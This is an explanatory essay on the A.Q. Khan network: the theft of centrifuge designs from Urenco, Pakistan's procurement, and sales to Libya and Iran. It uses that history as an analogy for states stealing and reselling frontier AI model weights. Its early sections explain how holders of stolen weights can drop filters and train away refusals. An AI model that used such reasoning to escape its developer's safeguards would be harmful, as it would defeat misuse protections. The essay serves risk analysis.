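# The A.Q. Khan network and the private resale of state weapons secrets, from stolen centrifuge designs to AI model weights

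## What was stolen and sold: centrifuge designs, bomb designs and AI model weights

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs from the European consortium Urenco in the 1970s, while working for one of its Dutch subcontractors, and built Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme on them. He headed its laboratory at Kahuta, later Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), until 2001. From the late 1980s he also sold the technology abroad. Iran, North Korea and Libya obtained centrifuge designs and parts through the suppliers, middlemen and front companies that had first bought for Pakistan. Libya also obtained bomb drawings. The trade collapsed between October 2003 and February 2004, when Italian authorities seized a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, Libya renounced its weapons programme, and Khan confessed. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf,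 pardoned him a day later and denied any government part in the sales. Many experts doubted the denial, according to the Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005).

The case bears on artificial intelligence because a state might also steal the weights of a leading AI model. A model's weights are the file of numbers that holds what it learned in training. Officers, officials or engineers in that state might then sell the weights, as Khan sold Pakistan's centrifuges. Who would buy them, and what would stop the sale?

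The attackers most able to steal a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) are the intelligence services of large states. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that AI companies will not do enough to keep them out, because no company in a race can accept a measure that slows its research by half. Yet these states have little reason to start an epidemic, since they already have weapons laboratories and have territory on which others could retaliate. The people who do want mass casualties, such as members of some terrorist groups, mostly lack the skill to break into a well-defended company.

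Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote this mismatch into its safety rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger protection once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, because it reasoned that the model should not add much to the harm they could already do. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help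 to novices with biological weapons. Version 2.2 is no longer in force. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February (Anthropic, 2026), and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

The reasoning in the 2025 text holds only as long as the state that steals a model keeps it. If an insider there sells a copy to an armed group, the group gets a model that it could never have stolen itself, taken by a state that the standard did not account for. The group could also get such a model if a government handed over the weights as a matter of policy or a developer published a comparable one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, Banerjee lists sale to other states among a thief's possible motives but doubts that the weights would be worth much, since published models may trail the frontier by only a couple of months.

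### Why enriched uranium is the hard part

The core of a nuclear bomb is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To get plutonium, a state has to run a reactor and then process the spent fuel in a shielded chemical plant. Khan's customers sought enriched uranium instead. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and to a far higher level for weapons. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the practical way to separate them is by their small difference in mass.

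A gas centrifuge uses that difference. Operators feed gaseous uranium into a cylinder that spins extremely fast. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, the lighter uranium-235 gathers nearer the centre, and the machine draws off two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the other. The gain from a single machine is tiny, so a weapons programme links thousands of them, and each one has to keep spinning without shaking itself apart.

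A bomb is hard to build, but producing the fissile material for it has usually been the larger task. The Manhattan Project spent roughly four-fifths of its money on the plants that made uranium and plutonium and a few per cent on the laboratory that designed the weapons. A state that could steal or buy finished material would skip most of the work. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted an estimate that 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium remained in the former Soviet Union, some of it vulnerable to theft.

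### What a buyer of centrifuges needs

A country that wants to enrich uranium with bought technology needs designs, components, people who can make the machines work, and uranium in the right form to feed them. Libya lacked each of these at one time or another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, published its final accounting in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which shows how each gap set the programme back.

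In January 1991 Libya received design documents and some parts for the L-1, its name for Pakistan's first centrifuge type, the P-1, but no complete machine. Libyan officials later told inspectors that the information had not been worth the price. Libya also ordered 10,000 of the more advanced L-2, Pakistan's P-2. Parts arrived in bulk from December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. The Council on Foreign Relations described the cargo seized in 2003 as a thousand centrifuges, while the Arms Control Association described it as centrifuge components. The second description fits better with what the inspectors found in Libya.

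Skill took longer to acquire than hardware. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but by Libya's account they never got a centrifuge to run. The network delivered twenty preassembled L-1 centrifuges in 1997, yet Libya did not successfully test a single machine until 2000. It lacked what engineers call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from someone who already has it, rather than from documents. Khan understood that customers would pay for this skill. His laboratory reportedly offered technical help around the clock, whereas earlier buyers had pieced their programmes together from separate middlemen.

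Libya also needed uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges take in as a gas. The country had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981 but had no plant to convert it. The parties discussed twenty tonnes of hexafluoride, and the network supplied about two.

Libya told the IAEA that in late 2001 or early 2002 it had received documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon, and that it had done no work on them. Inspectors judged that it lacked the capability to make the components. Diplomats quoted by the Taipei Times (2004) thought that the drawings originated in China and that Pakistan had sold them, while the Council on Foreign Relations called the warhead Pakistani-designed. The IAEA wrote that it had learned where most of the information probably came from, but it did not name a country. Its inspectors were more worried that much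 of the network's sensitive material, including weapon designs, existed as electronic files, which are easier to use and pass on.

Christopher Clary argued in a master's thesis, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists notice *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, that for the first time all the essentials for making a nuclear weapon were outside state control: the suppliers, the material, the enrichment technology and the warhead designs. This is slightly overstated for the material, at least in Libya's case, because Libya received uranium that it would still have had to enrich.

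### The rules that the trade evaded

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others acquire them, and all other members promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Iran, Libya and North Korea all belonged to the treaty when they began to buy from Khan. Pakistan never joined, so it had made no treaty promise about its exports, and inspectors had no right to enter Kahuta. When the IAEA wanted to know whether traces of enriched uranium found in Libya had arrived on second-hand equipment, it needed Pakistan to agree to hand over centrifuge parts for comparison, which Pakistan did in May 2005.

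Inspection rules also allowed a government to order centrifuges for years before it had to report them. Under the standard agreement, which took effect for Libya in 1980, a state declared its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors checked the declaration. The IAEA listed seven things that Libya had failed to report. All of them concern nuclear material or the design of a facility, and the purchase of centrifuge parts is not itself on the list. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, but Libya accepted it only in December 2003, after it had given up the programme.

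That left national export controls, under which governments license the sale of sensitive equipment by firms in their own countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had about forty members by 2004, coordinates which items they control. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan were not members, and the network used companies in all three. The IAEA traced Libya's centrifuge order to entities in thirteen countries. No single licensing office saw the whole order, and a manufacturer could plausibly claim ignorance. The Malaysian firm that made components said it had not known they were for Libya.

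Designs got past export controls even more easily. In 1986, engineers at one company drew up detailed plans for four nuclear facilities without knowing who the client was. They knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate. The plans reached Libya on microfiche through a middleman who was not involved in the centrifuge deals, and one government later told the IAEA that nobody had issued an export licence.

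### What model weights are

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers choose the general structure, called the architecture, and a long training run then adjusts billions or even trillions of numbers inside it, called the weights, until the function gives useful answers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says that access to the weights, which amount to a single computer file, is functionally the same as having trained the model.

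Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Weights of that generation ran to terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary disks. A seller can hand over a perfect copy and keep the original. The size of the weights helps the developer somewhat, because RAND expects very large files to be easier to monitor and harder to smuggle out. Once a state has the file, however, the developer's monitoring no longer matters, and an insider there faces only that state's own security.

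Possessing the weights also gives control over the model's behaviour. A developer that runs a model on its own servers trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters and monitoring. The filters are separate programs, so somebody who holds the weights can leave them out. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can wear them away, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains in connection with biological risk. When Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, users released "uncensored" versions of its smallest model within two days. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that a model whose weights were public might be unable to pass its tests against misuse.

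CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes what a model can do from which requests it will carry out, and places most of the hope for prevention in the second. That hope is weak for a stolen model because the new owner can change which requests it will carry out. The developer also can't see how the stolen model is used. NTIA, a US government agency, notes that models run locally are harder to monitor than models reached through a company's servers.

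According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips while the model runs. A top data-centre chip holds a few hundred gigabytes, so a model of several terabytes needs ten or more of them, although compression can shrink the file with some loss of quality. Serving one small group is far cheaper than serving the public. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. As NTIA points out, large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal takedown requests.

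| | Centrifuge and bomb designs | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Drawings, specifications and instructions, on paper and later as electronic files | Files of numbers |
| Size | Small: the papers that Libya surrendered came in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner | Terabytes for a large model, which fit on a few disks |
| What else a buyer needs | For enrichment: components, working skill and uranium feed. For a bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, and the means to make the weapon's parts | Specialised chips and power, the architecture, and people who can set the model up and run it |

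## 1972 to 1987: the theft from Urenco and Pakistan's buying network

Khan was not part of Pakistan's nuclear programme when he first worked on centrifuges. He had moved to Europe to study in 1961. In 1972, with a new doctorate in metallurgy from Leuven in Belgium, he took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm, on his thesis supervisor's recommendation. FDO did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded to make fuel for their power stations. In *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Breivik and Toft (2007) found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO or that he took the job to spy.

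Khan's job at FDO was to strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges so that they could spin faster. FDO obtained a limited security clearance for him, partly on the ground that his wife was Dutch, though she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. The clearance did not cover Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, but he went there within a week of starting work and repeatedly afterwards, with FDO's consent. He seems to have moved freely into the plant's more sensitive areas. The plant had strict rules, but its staff were relaxed about them. Because Khan read several languages, his superiors had him translate secret documents on centrifuge design. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this work came to include the advanced German designs, the G-1 and G-2, in late 1974, and he had unsupervised access to the papers for 16 days. When the affair became public, Urenco blamed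 FDO, FDO blamed the Dutch security authorities, and the authorities blamed Urenco.

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Bhutto had started a secret weapons programme soon after he took office in 1971, and the Indian test persuaded him to put far more money into it. Khan flew to Islamabad in December 1974, met Bhutto and argued for a bomb made with enriched uranium rather than plutonium. Officials advised him to go back to the Netherlands and learn more. His 16 days with the German designs therefore fell at about the time he began secretly working for his government. The contacts may have started earlier, since neighbours remembered cars with diplomatic plates outside his house from the spring of 1974, but they mentioned this only after investigators began asking.

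Dutch intelligence noticed that Khan asked technical questions unrelated to his own projects. After he reportedly asked more at a trade show in Switzerland, the authorities insisted that FDO take him off enrichment work. FDO did so in October 1975 but kept him employed. In December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by letter, effective March 1976.

Accounts of what Khan took with him differ. Breivik and Toft think he probably had Dutch and German centrifuge designs, assembly instructions, and a list of about a hundred firms that supplied FDO and Urenco. According to VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), an announcement for the Dutch radio programme Argos, he also obtained much more modern technology, and the Dutch government had kept this from parliament since 1979. The technical case came from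 the newsletter Nuclear Fuel, as summarised by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. Experts thought parts of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge resembled a later Dutch machine, the 4-M, though the resemblance does not show how the knowledge reached Pakistan.

### What Frits Veerman saw and reported

Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO and a friend of Khan's. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman noticed that Khan discussed sensitive matters with Pakistanis on the telephone and in the office. He later told government investigators that people he met through Khan seemed to expect him to give them information about the centrifuge project, and that he had received more than one offer of a free ticket to Pakistan.

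The date of Veerman's report matters because a warning in 1975 would have come while Khan was still in the country. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry inquiry into how the state had treated Veerman, drew on the surviving papers. It accepted that he telephoned FDO's parent company twice in 1975, anonymously, and that he told a director's secretary he was suspicious of a foreign colleague. It could not establish whether he had named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew the manager and Khan were on good terms. He first gave a specific account in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, to the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, then the Dutch security service. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO.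 He may have meant the anonymous calls.

Khan went on writing to Veerman from Pakistan, and in a letter of mid-1977 he asked for photographs of things that the Netherlands classed as state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's directors that summer. In October the firm applied for permission to dismiss him, saying it had too little work, and he lost his job in July 1978. He said that FDO had asked him to hand over Khan's letters and, when he refused, had told him to burn them or throw them away. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Beslissing op klacht*, the interior minister's ruling on a complaint by Veerman, quotes a 1980 police record of this statement. A year earlier, BVD officers had noted a similar account, which gave as the reason that a director thought it dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of the letter. FDO did have reason to worry, as its former lawyer recalled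 a judicial investigation into parts that the firm had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request.

In July 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it likely that FDO had changed Veerman's duties and then dismissed him because he had reported his suspicions, as the minister told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament. In 1986 the national ombudsman had concluded that the dismissal was not directly connected with what Veerman told the BVD. Both findings can be right, because the ombudsman was judging the security service and the Authority the employer.

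Veerman also accused the state of intimidating him, but the evidence for this is thinner. According to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), the authorities arrested him and interrogated him for three days in an Amsterdam prison. The ministry's officials traced only a summons to appear before an examining magistrate as a witness on 16 February 1983. Veerman estimated that security officers and police had questioned him about thirty times, but the files contain only three BVD interviews and one police interview. The officials could not disprove his version because much of the paperwork has vanished. Veerman's son, however, said that his father sometimes exaggerated. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book on the affair, defends the core of the story but doubts that the Dutch could have stopped Khan by taking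 Veerman seriously. He thinks better intelligence work might have stopped him.

Veerman died in February 2021. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022), the minister wrote to parliament that she deeply regretted how long he had waited for recognition but saw no grounds for compensation. The Whistleblowers Authority has since held lectures in his name. The anthropologist Jitske Kramer gave the second, *Veermanlezing* (2024).

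### The Dutch prosecution and the CIA

A Dutch government working group that completed its inquiry in October 1979 could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately kept secret data or passed them to a foreign power, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a critical account by a website on Dutch nuclear history. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for espionage. He appealed, and two years later the case collapsed because the authorities had never properly served him with the summons. This procedural ruling did not clear him of the theft. The criminal file has since disappeared, except for the record of the hearing and the verdict. Archive inspectors thought in 2005 that officials had probably destroyed the file under the normal rules, though they could not rule out that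 somebody had borrowed it and never returned it.

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who had been minister of economic affairs in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994, gave another reason why Khan never went to prison. He told Argos that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quoted him describing the American attitude as "give us all the information but do not hold that man". Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reported that, by his account, the Dutch had held back twice, in 1975 and 1986. A US State Department spokesman declined to comment on events so long ago, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

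Lubbers is a serious witness because he was in office on both dates, and he was not the first to make the claim. As Stop Wapenhandel noted, the New York Times had reported in December 2004 that the CIA twice held the Dutch back. The Carnegie Endowment also counts two occasions but puts them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Breivik and Toft place an American request before Khan left FDO. These accounts differ on the dates and may come from the same few officials. The 1986 episode can only concern a later visit to the Netherlands, after the Dutch conviction had been overturned.

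Lubbers was recalling events from up to thirty years earlier, and as a former minister he had some reason to shift the blame abroad. The court file is missing and the ministry's 2021 inquiry was about Veerman's treatment, so neither settles the matter. Still, American intelligence probably preferred to watch Khan rather than have him arrested. That would fit the later pattern that the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again* describes, in which US intelligence tracked him for more than two decades while Washington made little attempt to break up his network. Whether the Dutch had enough evidence to hold him in 1975 is a separate question, and Veerman gave his detailed account only in 1976.

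### The list of suppliers

Clary (2004) argues in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* that Khan's list of a hundred companies was perhaps more important than the drawings. Pakistan could not make centrifuge parts when Khan came home. The drawings would have told its engineers what a part should look like, but the list led them to firms that already had the tools, materials and experience to make such parts for Urenco. Khan boasted that a country which could not make sewing needles or good bicycles had taken up one of the most difficult technologies by buying everything it needed on the open market. He said of the European firms, "They literally begged us to buy their equipment."

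Pakistan's buying effort began before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Purchases grew over the following years, many of them from Dutch companies that Khan knew. Two firms delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. The Dutch government had asked them not to, but no export ban applied, and the firms would not give up so large an order. Breivik and Toft found the same attitude among most of the European companies that sold to Pakistan, including some that were partly state-run.

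Open buying worked less well for goods that could have only one purpose. British authorities investigated after Pakistan tried to buy inverters with specifications suited only to uranium enrichment, and Western governments paid closer attention from then on. Some suppliers insisted on IAEA supervision before delivering, and Pakistani buyers turned partly to smuggling. The United States cut off economic and military aid in 1977 and again in 1979, but waived both cutoffs from 1981 to 1989 because it needed Pakistan as an ally after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

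By then Khan had built up a circle of front companies, importers, financiers and middlemen, some of whom were old friends. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004), a report for Greenpeace, attributes his success partly to security failings and partly to help from former teachers and colleagues, some of whom did not know what they were helping with. Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied metallurgy with Khan at Delft, supplied the laboratory at Kahuta through his own company. A court sentenced him to a year in prison in 1985, but an appeal reduced this to six months' probation and a fine of 20,000 guilders. He kept exporting to Pakistan and later received another one-year sentence.

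*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein) links several men in the later Libyan deal to Pakistan's earlier buying. Gotthard Lerch worked in the 1970s and early 1980s for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment and a major supplier to Pakistan's programme. Investigators had suspected Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss, of selling centrifuge-related goods to Pakistan. Peter Griffin, a Briton, allegedly had a long connection with Khan. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) describes most of the central players as prosperous Westerners who exploited gaps in export law, mainly out of greed.

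Khan's engineers took shortcuts and put speed before precision, and their centrifuges broke down. A Western intelligence official told Clary's source that within five years these breakdowns had devastated the first cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges. The Kahuta plant was not fully operational until 1984, roughly eight years after Khan's return, even though Pakistan had a man trained on the original designs and could buy from the original suppliers.

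### KRL's freedom from oversight

Khan began his work in Pakistan in 1976 at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), under its chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan. According to *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012), he found it difficult to work under Munir or anybody else. Within a year he had moved to a separate laboratory that dealt only with enrichment, and in 1981 the military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, renamed it Khan Research Laboratories. The PAEC competed with Khan's laboratory and developed Pakistan's first nuclear weapons itself. Zia played the two men off against each other, siding first with Khan and later with Munir. The rivalry outlasted Zia, and in 1998, when the two organisations competed to run Pakistan's nuclear tests, Khan reportedly called the PAEC team "carpenters and blacksmiths" in a letter to the prime minister.

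Pakistani officials said in 2004 that Khan had broad autonomy and almost no oversight because they had designed the programme to be covert and to deliver results. According to Clary, four state agencies rigorously screened people who entered the nuclear establishment, but each organisation vetted its own senior staff, so Khan in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The army officers in charge of security at KRL were close to retirement and already thinking about their next income, which gave them a reason to please a man who might employ them. Khan could order aircraft to pick up parts, get containers through customs and travel widely. This freedom was useful as long as he was evading other countries' export controls on Pakistan's behalf, and an auditor's records of the purchases would have been a liability if they had leaked.

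The officials had an interest in this account, because if nobody had supervised Khan, nobody in government had approved the sales to which he had just confessed. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, still found the account broadly convincing after further research and argued that Khan was largely a rogue actor. Clary also thinks the problem could arise elsewhere, because a state rushing to get a weapon finds it hard to weigh an abstract notion of safety against its immediate need for speed and flexibility.

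### The Chinese bomb design

KRL's job was enrichment, but Khan's people apparently also held the bomb design, probably Chinese, that later reached Libya. The most detailed evidence of its origin is in the Libyan documents. According to Albright and Hinderstein, they include dated, handwritten English notes from lectures by named Chinese weapons experts. The notes also contain cryptic remarks mocking Munir Khan's rival programme, so the note-takers probably worked for A.Q. Khan. These remarks also make forgery less likely, since a forger would have had little reason to add them. Albright and Hinderstein date the transfer to the early 1980s and identify the design as a Chinese warhead that had been through a missile test.

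American officials suspected such help long before the Libyan papers surfaced. In a 1983 report, since declassified, the State Department speculated that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material and design a nuclear device. Chinese technicians also worked at Kahuta in the early 1980s, although Breivik and Toft note that the extent of official Chinese help is unknown. The lecture notes and the American report came to light separately, and together they make it likely that Chinese specialists taught a bomb design to Pakistani scientists. Neither shows who in Beijing approved it or what China received in return.

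### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and in 1987 Khan told an Indian journalist that his country could build one. He kept buying equipment, and Clary thinks he ordered more than Pakistan needed. Clary also thinks the surplus grew as KRL moved to more advanced centrifuges and no longer needed its older equipment. It is less clear that Khan over-ordered with customers in mind from the start, because a plant that had lost its first machines to breakdowns had good reason to keep plenty of spares.

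Khan was also the only would-be seller who had put together the pieces of the centrifuge technology market, which the supplier countries had deliberately kept fragmented. This had taken him years and a great deal of his government's money. His suppliers knew the specifications and had learned to work with him. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier quoted by the Independent Institute, exports paid the network's European members much more than Pakistan's secret programme had, and many of them stayed with Khan when he turned to exporting. Albright and Hinderstein think the export trade grew slowly out of the import business, partly to make a profit and partly to keep the foreign partners in work.

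Besides money, Khan was motivated by pan-Islamic views and resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology. From 1987 his scientists published technical papers on centrifuge construction that included details Western governments wanted to keep secret. Khan said the purpose was "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". The techniques were not revolutionary, and the papers served mainly to announce that Pakistan had mastered them, but they may also have served as advertising. Nobody outside KRL checked its stock against its needs, and the officers who guarded the laboratory had little incentive to ask what left it. Around 1987 Iran received its first centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary.

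## 1987 to 1999: designs and parts for Iran, and an offer that Iraq did not take up

Iran turned to the black market after it could not get nuclear technology legally. Before the 1979 revolution it had signed nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with American and European firms and agencies, but these came to nothing. In the mid-1980s it tried and failed to get research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. Iranian officials told the IAEA that Iran then decided to acquire enrichment technology illicitly. The fullest reconstruction of what Iran bought is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). Inspectors compared Iran's statements with the surviving documents, evidence of its purchases, and interviews with members of the Khan network.

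The Iranian state itself decided to buy. On 28 February 1987 the president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister that the activities "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March. Iran told the IAEA that no other institution took part, although most of the workshops that later made centrifuge parts belonged to military industrial organisations.

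Khan may have been in touch with Iran before this. Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), published by the Carnegie Endowment, lists a suspected secret agreement between Pakistan and Iran on peaceful nuclear cooperation, and two suspected visits by Khan to the Iranian reactor at Bushehr, in February 1986 and January 1987. Laufer does not know what Khan discussed there.

### The offer in Dubai

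Iranian officials met members of the network in Dubai in 1987. Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall* places the meeting in a hotel room. Dawn, relaying a Washington Post report, describes a dusty office and calls the sellers associates of Khan. The IAEA's reports refer only to "a foreign intermediary". In late 2007 the agency still did not know who had written the offer.

Iran showed inspectors that offer on 12 January 2005. It was a single handwritten page without dates, names, signatures or addresses, the IAEA's head of safeguards told the agency's board that June (*Implementation of Safeguards in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2005). The sellers offered a dismantled sample centrifuge with drawings and specifications, the plans for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 machines. They also offered supporting equipment, including a workshop and the means to make and cast uranium metal.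 *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) connects the casting equipment with making weapon components.

Iran said it had taken much less, only components of one or two dismantled centrifuges and their drawings and specifications. It bought some of the other equipment directly from other suppliers and denied ever receiving the casting equipment. The IAEA concluded in 2007 that this account of the 1987 purchase was consistent with its other information.

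The price is less certain. According to Corera, the Iranians paid around $3 million in 1987 for a set of designs. Laufer gives the same sum as the price of parts that arrived in 1994 or 1995, based on what B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman and Khan's chief lieutenant, told the Malaysian police. The $3 million probably belongs to the later deal, because Laufer names a source for it. He also cites reports that the whole 1987 package would have cost between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars.

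### Twelve years from drawings to a working machine

Iran had bought many technical documents. Those it later showed to inspectors included detailed drawings of the P-1, specifications for making and assembling the parts, and technical notes on performance. Many dated from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, when Khan's laboratory was learning to run the machine. Yet Iran told the IAEA that it did not successfully test P-1 centrifuges until the end of the 1990s. By Laufer's dates, Khan's laboratory had working prototypes and enriched its first uranium in April 1978, less than two years after Khan set it up.

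The comparison makes Khan look somewhat better than it should, because Iran made little effort at first. By its own account, it assigned three researchers to the project between 1987 and 1993. They studied how centrifuges behave and how the parts fit together, tried to have components made in Iran, and did not ask the network for help. Corera adds that Iran also struggled to buy parts using the designs. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, and it had an interest in persuading inspectors that its early work had been small.

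The years after 1993 are better evidence that drawings were not enough. By then Iran had a second set of drawings and parts for hundreds of machines, and it could question its suppliers. It still had trouble making components and building reliable centrifuges. According to the IAEA, the technical questions that AEOI staff asked the network support Iran's account of these difficulties. Iran also said that it kept the staff small until 1997, so some of the delay came from a lack of people. The purchase still saved Iran time. Albright and Hinderstein judge that even drawings and a few components let it skip many difficult research steps.

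### The second deal

Iran says that the network made the next approach, in 1993. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), somebody made an oral offer to an employee of an Iranian company that bought computers for the state planning organisation. The head of that organisation realised he had no authority over such a purchase and reported it to his superiors, and the AEOI took over. The IAEA could not confirm that the network had made the first approach, and members of the network gave a different account of the events leading up to the deal.

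The new offer covered P-1 documentation and components for 500 centrifuges. Shipping papers record four consignments in 1994 and 1995. According to the Malaysian police report on Tahir, Khan asked him to send two containers of P-1 machines to Iran. Pakistan had by then replaced the P-1 with the P-2, so Albright and Hinderstein see the sale as a way to dispose of surplus stock. The IAEA interviewed Libyan officials and middlemen and found that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods. Both accounts could be true if Khan had set aside old Pakistani parts for Libya and then sent them to Iran because it was ready sooner. No record of the containers' contents survives, so inspectors could not check.

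Many of the parts were poor. Iran said its officials met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about quality and get answers to technical questions. Albright and Hinderstein count thirteen official meetings, but they start from 1994. Corera writes that the relationship continued on and off until about 1999, and nobody has ruled out later contacts.

To make up for the bad components, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Iran told the IAEA this, and key members of the network confirmed it. Copying the drawings cost the sellers far less than supplying new parts would have.

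Iran said that it did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002 because it lacked the skills and was still struggling with the P-1. In September 2005 the IAEA was still not convinced, because the private contractor whom the AEOI hired in 2002 had modified the design soon after seeing the drawings, supposedly for the first time. Either a capable engineer in a country that had already learned to build a simpler centrifuge could use the drawings quickly, or Iran had started earlier than it admitted. In 2007 the agency accepted Iran's description of the contractor's work, relying on inspectors' visits to his workshop in 2004 and on his contract, progress reports and logbooks. It also found no credible sign that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or components in the 1990s, although some members of the network claimed to have supplied them.

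### How Iran's account changed

Iran corrected its story several times, usually after inspectors had found a document that did not fit.

| Subject | Iran's earlier statement | Iran's later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the 1987 deal | Only the one-page offer survived (January 2005) | Iran produced drawings and specifications in October and November 2005, and the prime minister's endorsement in November 2007 |
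| First meeting for the second deal | October 1994 | August 1993, after shipping papers showed a delivery in January 1994 |
| Arrival of one type of component | 1997 | 1995 |
| Receipt of the P-2 drawings | 1994 or 1995 | 1996 |

To check Iran's account of the 1993 meetings, inspectors asked to see the passport of the AEOI official who had travelled, and its stamps appeared to confirm two trips that year. Such checks show that Iran's final account is better than its first, but they can't show that it is complete. The agency pressed Iran about any contacts between 1987 and 1993, and about why the network had delivered similar P-1 drawings twice. Iran insisted that there had been no contacts in those years. In 2007 the agency called Iran's statements about that period "not inconsistent" with its findings, a weaker verdict than the one it gave on the 1987 purchase.

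Inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian centrifuge sites and found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Either Iran had secretly enriched uranium to a high level or the particles had come in on second-hand equipment. Iran said that they came from imported parts and that it had never enriched beyond 1.2 per cent with centrifuges. The IAEA tested this explanation against centrifuge parts that Pakistan handed over in May 2005. The results tended, "on balance", to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles, but they left the low-enriched particles unexplained. Samples from a place in another country where the network had stored Iran's parts contained no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's November 2005 report.

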